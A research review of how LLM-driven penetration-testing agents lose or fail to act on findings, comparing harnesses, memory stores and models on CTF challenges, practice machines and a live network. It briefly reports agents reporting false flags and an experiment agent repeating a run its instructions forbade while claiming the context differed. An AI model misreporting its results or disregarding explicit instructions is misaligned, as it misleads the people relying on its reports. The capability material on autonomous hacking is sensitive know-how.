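Wang and colleagues reported larger gains in September 2026. They compared Intentest with five other systems on 34 web challenges from past competitions, all using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The numbers below follow from the percentages they give:

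| System | Easy (11) | Medium (11) | Hard (12) | All (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Intentest solved twice as many challenges as the next best system, and the model doesn't account for the difference. It is unclear whether the graph does, because Intentest also has a scheduler, a recovery step for timed-out tasks, and intent guidance, which suggests what to try next. The intent guidance compares the current situation with attack patterns from past reports. It looks first for similar text, then for patterns whose links have the same shape, and asks the model for an idea if nothing matches.

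The ablation removed only this guidance. Intentest still solved the same challenges but needed more rounds, each a cycle of assembling the input, acting and writing back the result. It averaged 11 rounds instead of 7 for a solved challenge and 18.3 instead of 9.4 for a hard one. The guidance therefore saves time, but the experiment doesn't show what happens without the graph. The past reports could have contained solutions to the test challenges despite the team's efforts to exclude them, but such a leak can't explain the 30 successes, because Intentest solved the same 30 without the reports.

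Wang and colleagues say that removing the graph would mean rebuilding the system. They instead compare the system with VulnBot, whose agents share plain-text notes, but they acknowledge that VulnBot also differs in its tools and organisation. It would have been informative to make a smaller change, giving the same agents the same facts as a plain list with no links between them. If the agents did as well with the list, the benefit would come from storing verified facts, and the graph structure would matter little.

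VulnBot's failure logs include some state loss. VulnBot confused its own attacking machine with the target, searched for the flag in the wrong place, and repeated stages it had already completed. In other cases the flag appeared in the middle of a long output and the model left it out of its summary. A graph would have helped there only if the model had first recognised the flag as something to save. Wang and colleagues describe these patterns without counting them.

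These runs were probably too short to fill a context window. Each system had at most 40 rounds per challenge. *TraceLab* measured two token rates in coding sessions, and at the higher one, 2,800 tokens per round, 40 rounds produce 112,000 tokens. The seven rounds of an average Intentest success produce about 20,000. The totals would be higher if a round included several commands, but eviction probably still played a small part in most of these runs. Context rot is more plausible in the longer ones, such as VulnBot's failures, which lasted 33 rounds on average.

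Claude Code may also have scored zero on the hard challenges because it gave up early on some of them, which is a planning problem and has little to do with memory. It had been told that not every challenge has an answer and that it could report failure after a thorough effort. Its failed attempts at hard challenges ended after 20.5 rounds on average, compared with 31.7 for Intentest's.

One case study suggests that storing a fact is only part of the solution. On a hard challenge, Intentest discovered early that the website had exposed its source code. Without guidance, it didn't connect this with the later stages of the attack and scanned many unrelated pages. With guidance, it compared the leaked code with the public version of the same software and soon found the vulnerability.

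### Notes that agents write and don't read

Peng and colleagues ran the widest comparison of agents with different kinds of memory, testing 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two plain coding agents on 22 XBOW challenges. The plain agents were Claude Code and Kimi CLI, a similar tool, each with a terminal and a short prompt. All 15 used DeepSeek v3.2 and tried every challenge twice. Each success earned 2, 3 or 5 points depending on difficulty, so the maximum was 130.

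| Where the system keeps findings | Scores |
|---|---|
| Only in the transcript | CTFSOLVER 88, XBow-Comp 77, plain Kimi CLI 72, plain Claude Code 69, CyberStrike 55, newmapta 54, H-Pentest 48 |
| In notes that the harness puts in the prompt | SickHackShark 77, sub-agent 32 |
| In notes or files that the agents hardly used or filled badly | Tinyctfer 68, Cruiser 42, CHYing 40 |
| In a tree or graph | LuaN1ao 83, VulnBot 27, PentestGPT 18 |

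The two plain coding agents, which have general-purpose compaction but no store designed for penetration testing, beat nine of the 13 specialised systems. Systems with a tree or graph finished second, second to last and last, so a structured record doesn't predict a good score. The winner, CTFSOLVER, has neither a store nor compaction. It divides the work among several agents, so each has less to remember.

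Two specialised systems run on top of the same coding agents, so each can be compared with the plain agent. XBow-Comp uses Kimi CLI and scored five points more than Kimi CLI alone. Tinyctfer uses Claude Code, adds tools for reading and writing notes, and scored one point less than Claude Code alone. With two attempts per challenge, differences this small could easily be chance. Because of its extra rules, Tinyctfer also had to write a Python script for tests that plain Claude Code ran with a single command.

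Tinyctfer's notes didn't help because the agent made little use of them. The logs show that it wrote notes often but read them back only twice across all its runs. One reading came in the last round, when it was summarising its work, and the other led it to try the wrong kind of attack repeatedly. CHYing has a tool for saving successful findings, but its developers never connected the tool to any of its agents. Cruiser checks for important information only every sixth round, so it saves a finding only if the finding turns up in one of those rounds.

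SickHackShark's harness adds the notes to every call, so the model gets them without having to look them up. This fits the result in *Delivery, Not Storage*, where reinserting facts after each compaction helped the summaries keep them. LuaN1ao's planner similarly works from two graphs, one for tasks and one that links evidence to conclusions.

Peng and colleagues examined one challenge in which the agent must combine two weaknesses, a file upload and a flaw in how the site loads page templates. Of the 30 attempts, ten failed to find both weaknesses, eleven found them but never tried to combine them, four tried to combine them and failed, and five succeeded. LuaN1ao and SickHackShark each succeeded once, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the two systems' explicit records, which kept the first weakness available until the second was found. They treat CTFSOLVER's success as luck, since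 one of its parallel agents happened to pick up a clue another had left.

The remaining two successes weaken this argument because they came from the plain coding agents, which had no such records and also succeeded once each in two attempts. Peng and colleagues reply that LuaN1ao and SickHackShark had recorded what they needed in their failed attempts and failed for other reasons. SickHackShark completed the chain but mistook its own test text for the flag and stopped. That suggests the records worked, but the sample is only four attempts. With a stronger model, three single-agent systems without effective records solved the challenge reliably.

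The comparison provides little evidence about long engagements because the challenges are short and no transcript got long enough to trigger CyberStrike's compaction. It does show that agents often ignore their own notes when reading them is optional, and this problem would probably get worse in a longer run with more notes.

### Wrong, outdated and expensive records

A false entry can do more harm in a store than in a transcript, because an error in the transcript eventually drops out or gets buried, while the harness keeps returning a stored entry as an established fact. LuaN1ao's attempt at the challenge above failed because it mistook a Python application for a PHP one during early information gathering.

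Intentest accepts only facts that an agent has verified by execution, which should keep out many claims the model made up. This rule is harder to apply to the partial facts a model writes in the 90 seconds after a timeout, because it has to summarise incomplete logs without running anything further. PentestGPT v2 instead scores its evidence, giving 1.0 to a login that worked, 0.8 to a confirmed vulnerability with a known exploit, 0.5 to a version number that matches a known vulnerability and 0.3 to a guess. Its planner uses these scores to decide whether to attack or gather more information.

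Neither method protects against a target that returns false information. A honeypot is a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers, and it can return convincing evidence of a weakness that isn't there. Deng and colleagues say that such decoys can corrupt PentestGPT v2's picture of the network and lead it to follow false paths. Entries based on a decoy's output will pass a check that compares them with that output, because the agent did run the commands and receive it.

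Entries that were true when recorded can also become false. A password changes, a session closes, or a server restarts with different software. PentestGPT v2's time stamps let the agent see how old an entry is, but age doesn't reliably show whether the entry is still true. Intentest's facts are immutable, so "port 8080 is open" stays in the graph after the port closes. An agent can add a newer fact that contradicts it, but the model then has to notice which came later, as it would in a long transcript.

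An accurate record can still omit useful details. When a site rejected one of Tinyctfer's attempts, the agent recorded that the attempt was blocked but not the site's message about which characters it refused. Plain Claude Code had the full message in its transcript and could use it to choose the next attempt. Similarly, sub-agent's executor reports too little to its planner after a failure, so the planner sometimes assigns nearly the same task again. This counts as state loss under the test used here because the system as a whole had already established the result.

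Even a good store can return the wrong entry. The clearest evidence comes from stores of general attack knowledge. Peng and colleagues tested six systems that can search such a store during a run, and four of them scored higher without it. Most of the changes were small, but Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57 because the store's examples of common passwords had narrowed its guesses, leaving it stuck at login pages. XBow-Comp retrieved advice about an unrelated kind of login flaw and spent a long time following it. In another run it retrieved two pieces of advice, tried the first, and never returned to the second.

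Findings about the target are more relevant than general advice, so these results probably overstate the danger for engagement state. But the risk grows with the size of the network. A store with 200 credentials for one company contains many similar entries. If a search returns ten of them, the model has ten plausible passwords to try, and trying them all may trigger an account lockout.

Keeping a store up to date also takes time and model calls. LuaN1ao averaged 3,261 seconds on the easy challenges it solved, about ten times as long as plain Kimi CLI (321 seconds). On medium challenges it took about three times as long as Kimi CLI. The graphs account for only part of the difference, because LuaN1ao also uses several agents to plan, reflect and replan. The extra work is hard to justify on a challenge that takes five minutes, but it makes more sense on a network where losing one password means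 breaking into a machine again.

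## Forgetting a finding and failing to act on it

An agent with complete records can still repeat its work. It may have the password, the list of services and the failed logins in its context but fail to work out what to do with them, so it scans the same server again or tries another variation of a failed attack. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, separates planning, which decides the next step, from memory, which supplies the information for that decision. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* argues that planning and memory address different failures and that neither can make up for the other. If most repeated work comes from poor planning, better records will do little to prevent it.

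### What each explanation predicts

Either failure can lead the agent to repeat a scan, leaving the same entry in the command log. The two differ in the agent's messages, the text the model received, and how the agent responds when someone supplies the finding again.

| | Forgetting | Failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages | Treat the finding as unknown | Mention the finding, or base a task on it |
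| The next actions | Repeat a scan, or obtain the same password twice | Vary a failed attack, or examine the same service in ever smaller pieces |
| The model's input | Lacks the finding, or has it buried in a lot of other text | Contains the finding |
| Restating the finding | Changes what the agent does | Changes little |

The last row is the best guide because it tests the cause directly. The messages settle only some cases. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent teams that were answering questions and writing programs. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed. In 19 of those, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged, which can't be forgetting. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent ever mentioned it. Those 41 could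 be cases of context rot, or the agents may have noticed the evidence and thought it unimportant. (Claude labelled the runs, and nobody has yet measured how often human readers would agree with it.)

An agent can also have a finding but treat it as unreliable. On longer tasks, VulnBot, one of the systems Intentest's developers tested, treated flags it had already obtained as doubtful and rechecked them. Wang and colleagues attributed this to unreliable memory and self-doubt. Rechecking a flag for no new reason is still state loss by this report's definition, but storing the flag more securely wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had it.

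*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a similar case outside security. An agent running machine-learning experiments tried the same training length at least six times, although its instruction file listed that length as a failure that should not be tested again. The agent justified the repeats by claiming that the context was different this time. The paper attributes the behaviour partly to the limited context window and the lack of a lasting record of failures. But the instruction file was such a record, so if the harness loaded it in every run, the agent repeated the experiment with the warning in its context window.

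### A database that keeps more than the planner sees

In September 2026, a team at the University of Virginia published a direct test of the forgetting explanation in *Big Enough to Break Out*. Lost context had been the most common cause of failure in the 2023 PentestGPT trials, so the team gave two PentestGPT systems better access to their earlier findings and looked for an improvement. One was the original design, in which a person runs the commands. The other was the project's newer autonomous harness, which divides the work between two model roles, a Supervisor and an Executor, and a controller made of ordinary code:

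1. The Supervisor reads a selection from a database and picks one task, or proposes that the run is complete. It can add at most one new task at a time, and must then pick that task immediately.
2. The controller checks the decision and passes the task to the Executor.
3. The Executor runs the commands and reports what it found.
4. The controller checks that each reported finding is an exact excerpt of real output, then saves it in the database.

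Every Supervisor and Executor session starts with no memory of earlier ones. The Supervisor therefore has only what the selection contains: the open tasks, the four most recently closed tasks, six recent findings, whatever the current work depends on, and some history and error reports. The Executor gets even less, mainly its own task and the evidence behind it.

A stored fact can therefore be missing from the model's input. If each turn of the invented engagement were one task, the password from turn 6 would still be in the database at turn 40, but it would have left the list of recent findings long before. The Supervisor would see it only if an open task depended on it. Otherwise, the effect on its next decision would be the same as if the password had been cut from a transcript or dropped from a summary.

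The database also omits some information. According to PentestGPT's documentation, when a command's output is too long, the harness accepts at most the last 4,000 characters as a finding and doesn't accept that excerpt as proof that a task is complete. A separate log keeps the full output. Because the database stores only excerpts of output, a conclusion that the Supervisor draws from several findings has no entry of its own unless the Supervisor turns it into a task.

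The documentation calls the resulting loss of progress "controller convergence" and describes it as the harness's main demonstrated performance problem. It says the Supervisor orders the same discovery work again after older results fall out of its view. The project's report on its failed run against Enigma, a longer practice machine, instead blames over-decomposition, in which the Supervisor split the work into more and more small tasks. It kept ordering discovery and enumeration and never chose a task to exploit anything. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, and the Virginia team set out to see which diagnosis the evidence favoured.

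### The added memory layer and the two counts

Coverage memory, an addition to the autonomous harness, copies each saved finding into a set of text notes. Ordinary code does the copying, so it needs no extra model calls. Before proposing more discovery work, the Supervisor can check the notes to see whether the agent has already examined that part of the target.

At first the Executor could read the notes too, and it sometimes spent its limited turns looking things up. In one case that left it a step short of administrator control, so the team restricted the notes to the Supervisor.

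The version for the older harness instead puts a summary of confirmed findings and dead ends before each new piece of tool output, so the model always receives it. Writing the summary takes an additional model call in every cycle (one round of planning a task, running it and reading the output). Any comparison with the plain harness therefore measures the combined effect of the extra information and the extra model calls.

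The team counted repeated discovery in two ways to detect forgetting in the autonomous harness. The strict count includes only tasks repeated with the same objective. The loose count includes every time the agent returns to a surface it has already examined (a surface is a part of the target open to attack, such as a web application).

The loose count is bound to include sensible work, since a new password is a good reason to return to a login page. The strict count can miss repeated work that is worded differently, such as "list the shared folders on the file server" and "enumerate file shares on the server." The team reviewed the cases in between by hand but doesn't give a separate count of them.

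### Results on three short targets

The targets were three public practice machines. Metasploitable 2 has several independent weaknesses, any of which is enough. Bob and Tr0ll each require a chain of steps, which the team scored against a checklist of 14 subtasks, giving credit only when the log contained direct evidence. The autonomous harness ran Claude Opus 4.8 and solved every target in every run that the team counted:

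| Target | Memory layer | Runs solved | Decisions per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Off | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | $0.82 |
| Metasploitable 2 | On | 2 of 2 | 3.0 | $0.79 |
| Bob | Off | 3 of 3 | 9.3 | $5.99 |
| Bob | On | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | Off | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $3.60 |
| Tr0ll | On | 3 of 3 | 6.3 | $3.04 |

The strict count was zero in all 17 runs. The loose count was at most four returns in any run, and the agent had recorded new evidence before each one. There was no repeated work for the layer to remove, so the runs can't show whether it would remove any.

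The only apparent benefit was on Tr0ll, where the agent made 30% fewer decisions with the layer. The Virginia team doesn't attribute this to the layer, because neither version repeated any discovery there and the runs varied a lot. On Bob, for example, the cost of a run without the layer ranged from $1.84 to $10.28.

The Supervisor used the notes, unlike some of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested. On Bob, it read at least one page in 16 of 27 decisions. On Metasploitable 2, its output per decision rose by about 18% and the stored text it received roughly doubled. Total token use hardly changed, because the Executor used fewer tokens.

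The older harness ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the team tested the harness's memory summary only on Metasploitable 2. The agent solved the machine in an average of 2.4 cycles with or without the summary, but the summary nearly tripled reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds. All five runs with the summary were slower than all five without it. If the summary made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 250 times, so the slowdown is probably real despite the small sample.

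A run of two or three cycles leaves almost nothing to forget, so this test shows the summary's drawbacks but can't show a benefit. PentestGPT v2's memory component did improve results on the much longer GOAD runs. The Virginia team acknowledges that its three machines were too short to show a benefit, and recommends choosing test targets by whether early findings can leave the planner's view, not by nominal difficulty.

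They nevertheless go further in their conclusion, stating that no finding ever left the planner's view in the autonomous runs. The harness's limits make that doubtful. By the ninth decision on Bob or Tr0ll, about eight tasks had closed, and the Supervisor sees only the latest four plus any that the current work depends on, so some earlier results had probably left its view. The agent succeeded without them.

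The absence of repeats therefore shows only that the agent didn't redo the work, perhaps because it no longer needed the results. The agent may also have been following a route from its training data, since all three machines have public walkthroughs.

### Three stalled runs in the older harness

The older system stalled on the two harder machines, once on Bob and twice on Tr0ll. The team reviewed all three transcripts:

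- On Bob, the agent gained a foothold and completed 7 of 14 subtasks. It then spent about six cycles varying one idea for raising its privileges. It never found the chain of credentials that leads to administrator control.
- In the first Tr0ll run, the agent completed 9 subtasks and located a folder in which the name of a file is itself the password. It took the file's contents, a decoy, for the password instead, and then guessed logins for about ten cycles.
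- In the second Tr0ll run, the agent completed 7 subtasks. For roughly two-thirds of the run, it enumerated the remote login service and analysed a packet capture (a recording of network traffic) as though it had not done so before. It later extracted an address from a program, misread it as a location in memory when it was a path on the website, and was still tracing it in a debugger when the run ended.

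The agent clearly lost state in the second Tr0ll run, and the team counted at least three instances. It lost a lot of time to this forgetting, but the run ended because the agent had the address but misunderstood it. The older harness trims the conversation to about forty messages, so it may have dropped the earlier analysis.

The team concludes that these runs were limited by how the agent chose and committed to a hypothesis, and that each transcript already contained the evidence for a way forward. That fits the first Tr0ll run only loosely, although the agent did commit to a wrong hypothesis, that the file contained the password. On Bob, part of the evidence was missing because the agent hadn't found the credentials it needed. Both runs involve fixation, but a planner that switched approach sooner would still have needed to recognise the filename as a password on Tr0ll, or to know to look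 for the credentials on Bob.

These three runs are also the ones where a memory summary might have helped. The team never used one on Bob or Tr0ll, so the only run in the study with clear forgetting was never repeated with a summary.

### Three runs on Enigma

The team ran the autonomous harness three times on Enigma, a HackTheBox machine, to see whether it fails differently on a longer chain. They used Claude Opus 5, allowed 60 Supervisor decisions per run, and left the memory layer off. All three runs used up their decisions without gaining a foothold.

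The final records contain between 56 and 59 tasks each. One was discovery, 24 to 26 were enumeration, and 27 to 32 were tests of possible weaknesses. Two records contain no task to exploit anything, and the third contains four, all unsuccessful. (In one run the target crashed, and restoring it removed an exploitation task from the record, which may account for one of the two zeros.)

The strict count was again zero. The loose count was 20 to 25 returns per run, all to the two surfaces that Enigma exposes. The returning tasks all had different objectives, and each followed newly recorded evidence, so the team concludes that the planner was subdividing the same surfaces and had not forgotten them. The task counts fit that reading, since an agent that had forgotten its scan would probably order another broad discovery task, and each run had only one.

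Neither count is strong evidence, though. Every Supervisor session starts fresh and writes its objective from scratch, so a Supervisor that had forgotten an earlier task would rarely word the new one identically. The loose count is close to its maximum if it covers only discovery and enumeration. With two surfaces and 25 to 27 such tasks per run, nearly every task after the first two returns to an earlier surface, whether or not the planner remembers anything.

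New evidence before each return is also a weak justification for returning, because the harness normally saves something after every task. The evidence has to bear on the surface being revisited. The team calls these runs stalls, which it defines as sustained periods with no new finding or approach. Unless that label is wrong, the new evidence was not progress and was a poor reason to go back.

Stored findings were also most likely to go unseen by the Supervisor on Enigma. Late in a run, more than 50 tasks had closed, but the Supervisor's list of recently closed tasks showed four. The Virginia team writes that the harness never lost stored findings, which is true of the database, but the Supervisor's input may not have included them all. The team names running Enigma with the memory layer on as the next experiment.

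A smaller check may be possible without new runs. According to PentestGPT's documentation, the harness saves the exact input of every session. For each of the 20 to 25 returns, someone could search that input for the earlier result. If the result was missing, they could add it and rerun the decision to see whether the Supervisor picks something else.

The harness's rules may also discourage exploitation. Its audit checks that every exploitation task rests on a current test result, and the Supervisor can't queue a sequence of steps for later. Suppose that at decision 20 the Supervisor identifies two minor weaknesses that might be combined. It can order a test of one, but the next Supervisor session receives the result without the reasoning behind the test, except for whatever the task's objective mentions. The log would then look as if the Supervisor never followed through on an idea, even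 if each session had planned sensibly and the harness had failed to pass the plan on. The study ran Enigma with only one harness, so it can't distinguish this from poor planning by the model.

### How often agents fail to act on what they know

Agents can plan badly even when they have all the information they need. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in fully specified environments with no randomness. Agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, while agents that looked several steps ahead recovered consistently. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security company Irregular describes something closer to the Enigma pattern. Agents given a whole domain hosting nine challenges, instead of one challenge at a time, jumped between subdomains and seldom pursued promising leads in depth. Each success cost 2 to 2.5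 times as much. A human tester given the same task narrowed the search as interesting signals appeared.

These examples don't show how much of the failure in penetration tests comes from planning. *Discovery or Memorization?* sorted 1,353 failed attempts by six agents to find flaws in the business rules of real applications:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Never worked out which rule the application should enforce | 34.6% |
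| Could not carry out or sustain a test | 24.2% |
| Pursued the wrong thing | 22.3% |
| Misjudged its own results | 14.4% |
| Did not use decisive evidence it had already seen | 4.5% |

The last row is closest to the Virginia team's account of its stalled runs but covers only about 61 attempts. In one of them, Kimi K2.6 read the source code that stops a running job and saw that it didn't check who owned the job, but never tested whether one user could stop another user's job. Far more often, the agent hadn't inferred the rule that would have made its observations useful.

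The 24.2% row mixes the two explanations, because it includes fixation loops and aimless enumeration as well as the loss of accounts and workflow state that a test needed. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5, which left little time for forgetting. The table therefore can't show which explanation matters more in a long engagement.

Agents seem to forget findings and fail to act on them more often in longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot-control tasks. Their labels separate facts that dropped out of the context, facts that were still there but ignored, and planning errors. The first two are memory failures, and together with false assumptions they account for 27.5% of all failures. The other 72.5% include planning errors, misread instructions, changes in the environment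 and mistakes carried forward. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks lengthened.

MazeRunner provides the most direct comparison on penetration tests. It keeps a stored record of tasks and clues, and a separate agent, the Reviewer, examines failed tasks and recommends whether to fix them or move on. Li and colleagues removed each in turn, using GPT-5.2 on five machines. The full system completed 73.5% of subtasks. Without the stored record it completed 58.8% and used about 27% more resources, and without the Reviewer it completed 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens.

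Both parts helped, and diagnosing failures helped more than keeping records. However, the gap between the two is only about seven points on five machines, and the full system had already gained access to all five, which favours it in any comparison. Neither part is purely memory or purely planning. The stored record includes the task graph, so removing the record also removes part of the plan, and the Reviewer searches the output of failed tasks for clues that the other agents missed.

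Poor planning can also cause forgetting. Deng and colleagues found that agents can use up their context on unpromising lines of attack before they finish an attack chain. In the invented engagement, the agent probes the web application for 25 turns before moving on. If it had spent 90 turns there, the password from turn 6 would no longer fit in a 128,000-token window, and the agent might have had to break in again to get it. Someone labelling that log would see a forgotten password, but the agent could have avoided the loss by moving on sooner, with no change to its memory.

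## Whether longer windows and newer models reduce the failure

Developers have since replaced most of the models behind the failure counts above, and context windows have grown from at most 32,000 tokens in the GPT-4 of the 2023 trials to 1 million in Claude Fable 5. Agents may therefore lose engagement state less often, the losses may do less harm, or the problem may have gone away, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

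### Rarer, less harmful or gone

Showing that state loss has become rarer requires counting it under the same labelling rules, on the same target and with the same harness, and adjusting for the length of the run. A model that loses a fact once every 50 calls and stops after 100 has two losses per run. One that loses a fact once every 200 calls and continues for 1,000 has five, although it loses facts at a quarter of the rate per call.

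The harm can shrink even if the losses continue. Suppose the agent in the invented engagement loses the password from turn 6, opens the settings file again and logs in at turn 42 instead of turn 40. This state loss adds two calls, but the engagement still succeeds. To measure the harm, a researcher could restore the lost fact and see whether the outcome changes. A rising success rate is weaker evidence of reduced harm because newer models also have more knowledge of attacks, make fewer syntax errors and plan better.

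One clear case in a current model is enough to refute the claim that state loss has gone. Clean runs can never prove the claim, but they can limit how common the failure is. If $n$ independent runs contain no state loss, the highest rate per run that remains plausible (at 95% confidence) is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model shows no failures in 12 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs without a failure, that limit falls to 3%. The runs also have to be long enough for the agent to lose engagement state. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated no task in the Virginia team's 17 runs, but those runs averaged fewer than ten decisions.

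### The same harness with different models

The largest set of comparisons comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran existing penetration-testing systems with one model after another. Across five systems, scores on the web challenges rose from 27–39% with GPT-4o to 40–49% with GPT-5. On GOAD, none of the five compromised more than 2 of the 5 hosts. Four of the systems also ran with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the limit of 2 hosts still held. These are the averages for those four systems:

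| Model | Web challenges solved | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 5.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, standard mode | 47% | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 55% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking mode | 56% | 8.3 | 1.8 |

The newer models helped more on GOAD than the limit of 2 hosts suggests. The average rose from none to 1.8 of 5 hosts, a gain of 35 percentage points, compared with 24 points on the web challenges. But Deng and colleagues report that the existing systems got a first foothold and then failed to move on to other machines. An agent needs its earlier credentials most at that stage, so the pattern fits state loss, although poor planning would also produce it.

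Longer windows don't explain much of the improvement. Letting GPT-5.2 reason at greater length raised its web score by eight points with no change in window size. The original PentestGPT gained 15 points on the web challenges between GPT-4o and GPT-5, as much as any other system. If the tested version kept the original limit of five exchanges per input, its gain must have come from a better model.

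A better harness helped about as much as a better model. PentestAgent went from 34% of the web challenges, 6 machines and no GOAD hosts with GPT-4o to 61%, 9 machines and 2 hosts with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. With the same model, PentestGPT v2 reached 85%, 12 machines and 4 hosts. The model upgrade added 27 points and the harness upgrade 24, and each added 3 machines and 2 hosts. PentestGPT v2 has new tools and a new planner as well as a memory database, so memory accounts for only part of the harness gain.

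None of these scores measures forgetting. Deng and colleagues labelled the 200 failed traces from runs with four models, but they report context forgetting for all four together. Splitting the labels by model would be an easy first test of whether GPT-5 forgets less than GPT-4o. It could detect only a large difference, though, because an even split would leave about 50 traces per model, perhaps nine of them with forgetting.

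### Two statements about the window

Deng and colleagues describe PentestGPT's summaries as a workaround for small context windows, a constraint that "largely dissolves as models gain native million-token support". This seems to conflict with their claim that keeping state outside a "degrading context" remains a challenge however strong the model is.

The two are compatible if the first is about eviction and the second about context rot. A million-token window can hold a whole GOAD run, so the harness doesn't need to delete anything, but the model may still overlook a password in the middle of the run.

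The evidence for the first statement is that the systems' scores moved closer together as the models improved. The best web score was 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o and 22.5% higher with GPT-5. In points, however, the gap shrank only from 12 to 9, and it was 11 for the four systems that ran with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, so the trend is weak. The narrowing is also little evidence about the effect of window size, because the typical web challenge takes about a dozen calls, which would not fill even GPT-4o's window.

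The direct evidence for the second statement is the test in which accuracy fell once the window was more than 40% full. That test used models from 2024. Newer models handle long inputs much better, although they still get worse at chained lookups as the input grows. Better models are therefore reducing the problem, but the evidence doesn't show whether it will disappear.

PentestGPT v2 starts compressing text when the context window is 40% full and removes older parts of the attack path once it is more than 70% full. With a larger window, the same rules would keep more text, but a long enough run would still trigger them.

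The remaining failures of PentestGPT v2 provide some evidence that state loss now matters less to the outcome. Its best configuration failed nine web challenges. Deng and colleagues attribute four of those to slow attacks that extract data through response times, and five to multi-stage attacks missing from its reference library. It also failed one practice machine, which used an undocumented protocol. In a live HackTheBox competition in 2025, it completed 10 of 13 new machines with Claude Opus 4.1 and ran out of attack paths on the other three. Deng and colleagues attribute none of these failures to forgetting, but PentestGPT v2 was built to prevent forgetting, so these results don't show how the newer models would perform without the database.

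### Changing the model without adapting the harness

Peng and colleagues also changed the model inside fixed systems, replacing DeepSeek v3.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning version. The models that lead general benchmarks did not consistently perform best in these systems. Within a single system, the models differed in how they planned tasks and which tools they tended to use. Peng and colleagues conclude that developers need to adapt a harness to each model.

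Progress is hard to measure by changing only the model, because a harness written around an older model's weaknesses may limit a newer one, for example by trimming its history to ten messages. But if the researcher adapts the harness to each model, the comparison no longer isolates the model's effect. The most informative design would probably run each model in both an unchanged harness and an adapted one.

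Eight of the 13 specialised systems reported a false flag on at least one challenge, and replacing the model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not stop this. A false flag is usually a misreading or an invention, so it isn't state loss, but it shows that a failure can persist across several models. However, the stronger model reliably solved the challenge with two combined weaknesses, which suggests that a good enough model can sometimes do without records on short tasks.

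### Sixteen hours on a university network

Web challenges are too short to show how agents cope with a long engagement. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents and ten human professionals on a university's live computer science network, with about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. They ran their own system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours in each of two configurations but scored only the first ten hours, to match the human testers' time.

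ARTEMIS gets its long runs from its harness:

1. Before the work starts, the system writes a long, nested to-do list, partly to keep the supervisor model's context small.
2. The supervisor gives tasks to sub-agents, which ran up to eight at a time and report back. It can write and read notes, read the sub-agents' logs and search its own history.
3. A separate component checks that each finding is in scope, new and reproducible before the system submits it.
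4. When the supervisor declares the job finished with time remaining, the harness summarises the context, clears it and starts a new session from the summary.

The last step is a handoff, so ARTEMIS can lose information when it summarizes, but it can recover omitted details from its notes and searchable history.

The harness greatly affected how long the same model worked. GPT-5 ran for the full 16 hours in ARTEMIS, but it declared itself done in under 20 minutes in OpenAI's Codex and in just under two hours in an agent called CyAgent. Its total scores, which combine the difficulty and severity of the findings, were 53.2, 38.6 and 19.4 respectively. On Cybench, a set of short challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A harness built for long work therefore seems to help mainly on long tasks. But the Codex and CyAgent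 runs ended because the model declared the work finished, so their low scores don't show that it forgot anything.

The better ARTEMIS configuration came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. It switched the supervisor among Claude, OpenAI and Gemini models between sessions and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The other configuration used GPT-5 throughout, and 6 of its 11 findings were valid. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to model strength, but the two configurations also differed in whether the supervisor model changed, and each ran only once.

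Repeated scans and lost credentials aren't counted, but the list of submissions includes one possible sign of state loss. The GPT-5 configuration reported open file shares on one machine, then submitted the same kind of finding for 18 machines, and the judges marked the second report as a duplicate. The agent may have forgotten the first report or may have meant to extend it. Because the checking component rejects duplicates, others may never have reached the judges. One of the human professionals also submitted the same finding twice.

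Another professional noted a directory server as worth investigating later and never went back to it. ARTEMIS found the same kind of opening and immediately started a sub-agent to examine it. Acting on a finding at once leaves less to remember, and an agent that can run eight tasks in parallel can do this more often than a person can. But the habit also led ARTEMIS to report a minor flaw in a remote-control device and move on, missing a far more serious flaw in the same device that 80% of the professionals found.

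That omission doesn't look like forgetting. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each one at least once. They conclude that it could carry out the attacks but had difficulty recognising the vulnerabilities. They also note that ARTEMIS left longer gaps between submissions than people did, which they read as a sign of impressive long-term performance. Repeated work would also produce long gaps, and telling the two apart would require the command logs.

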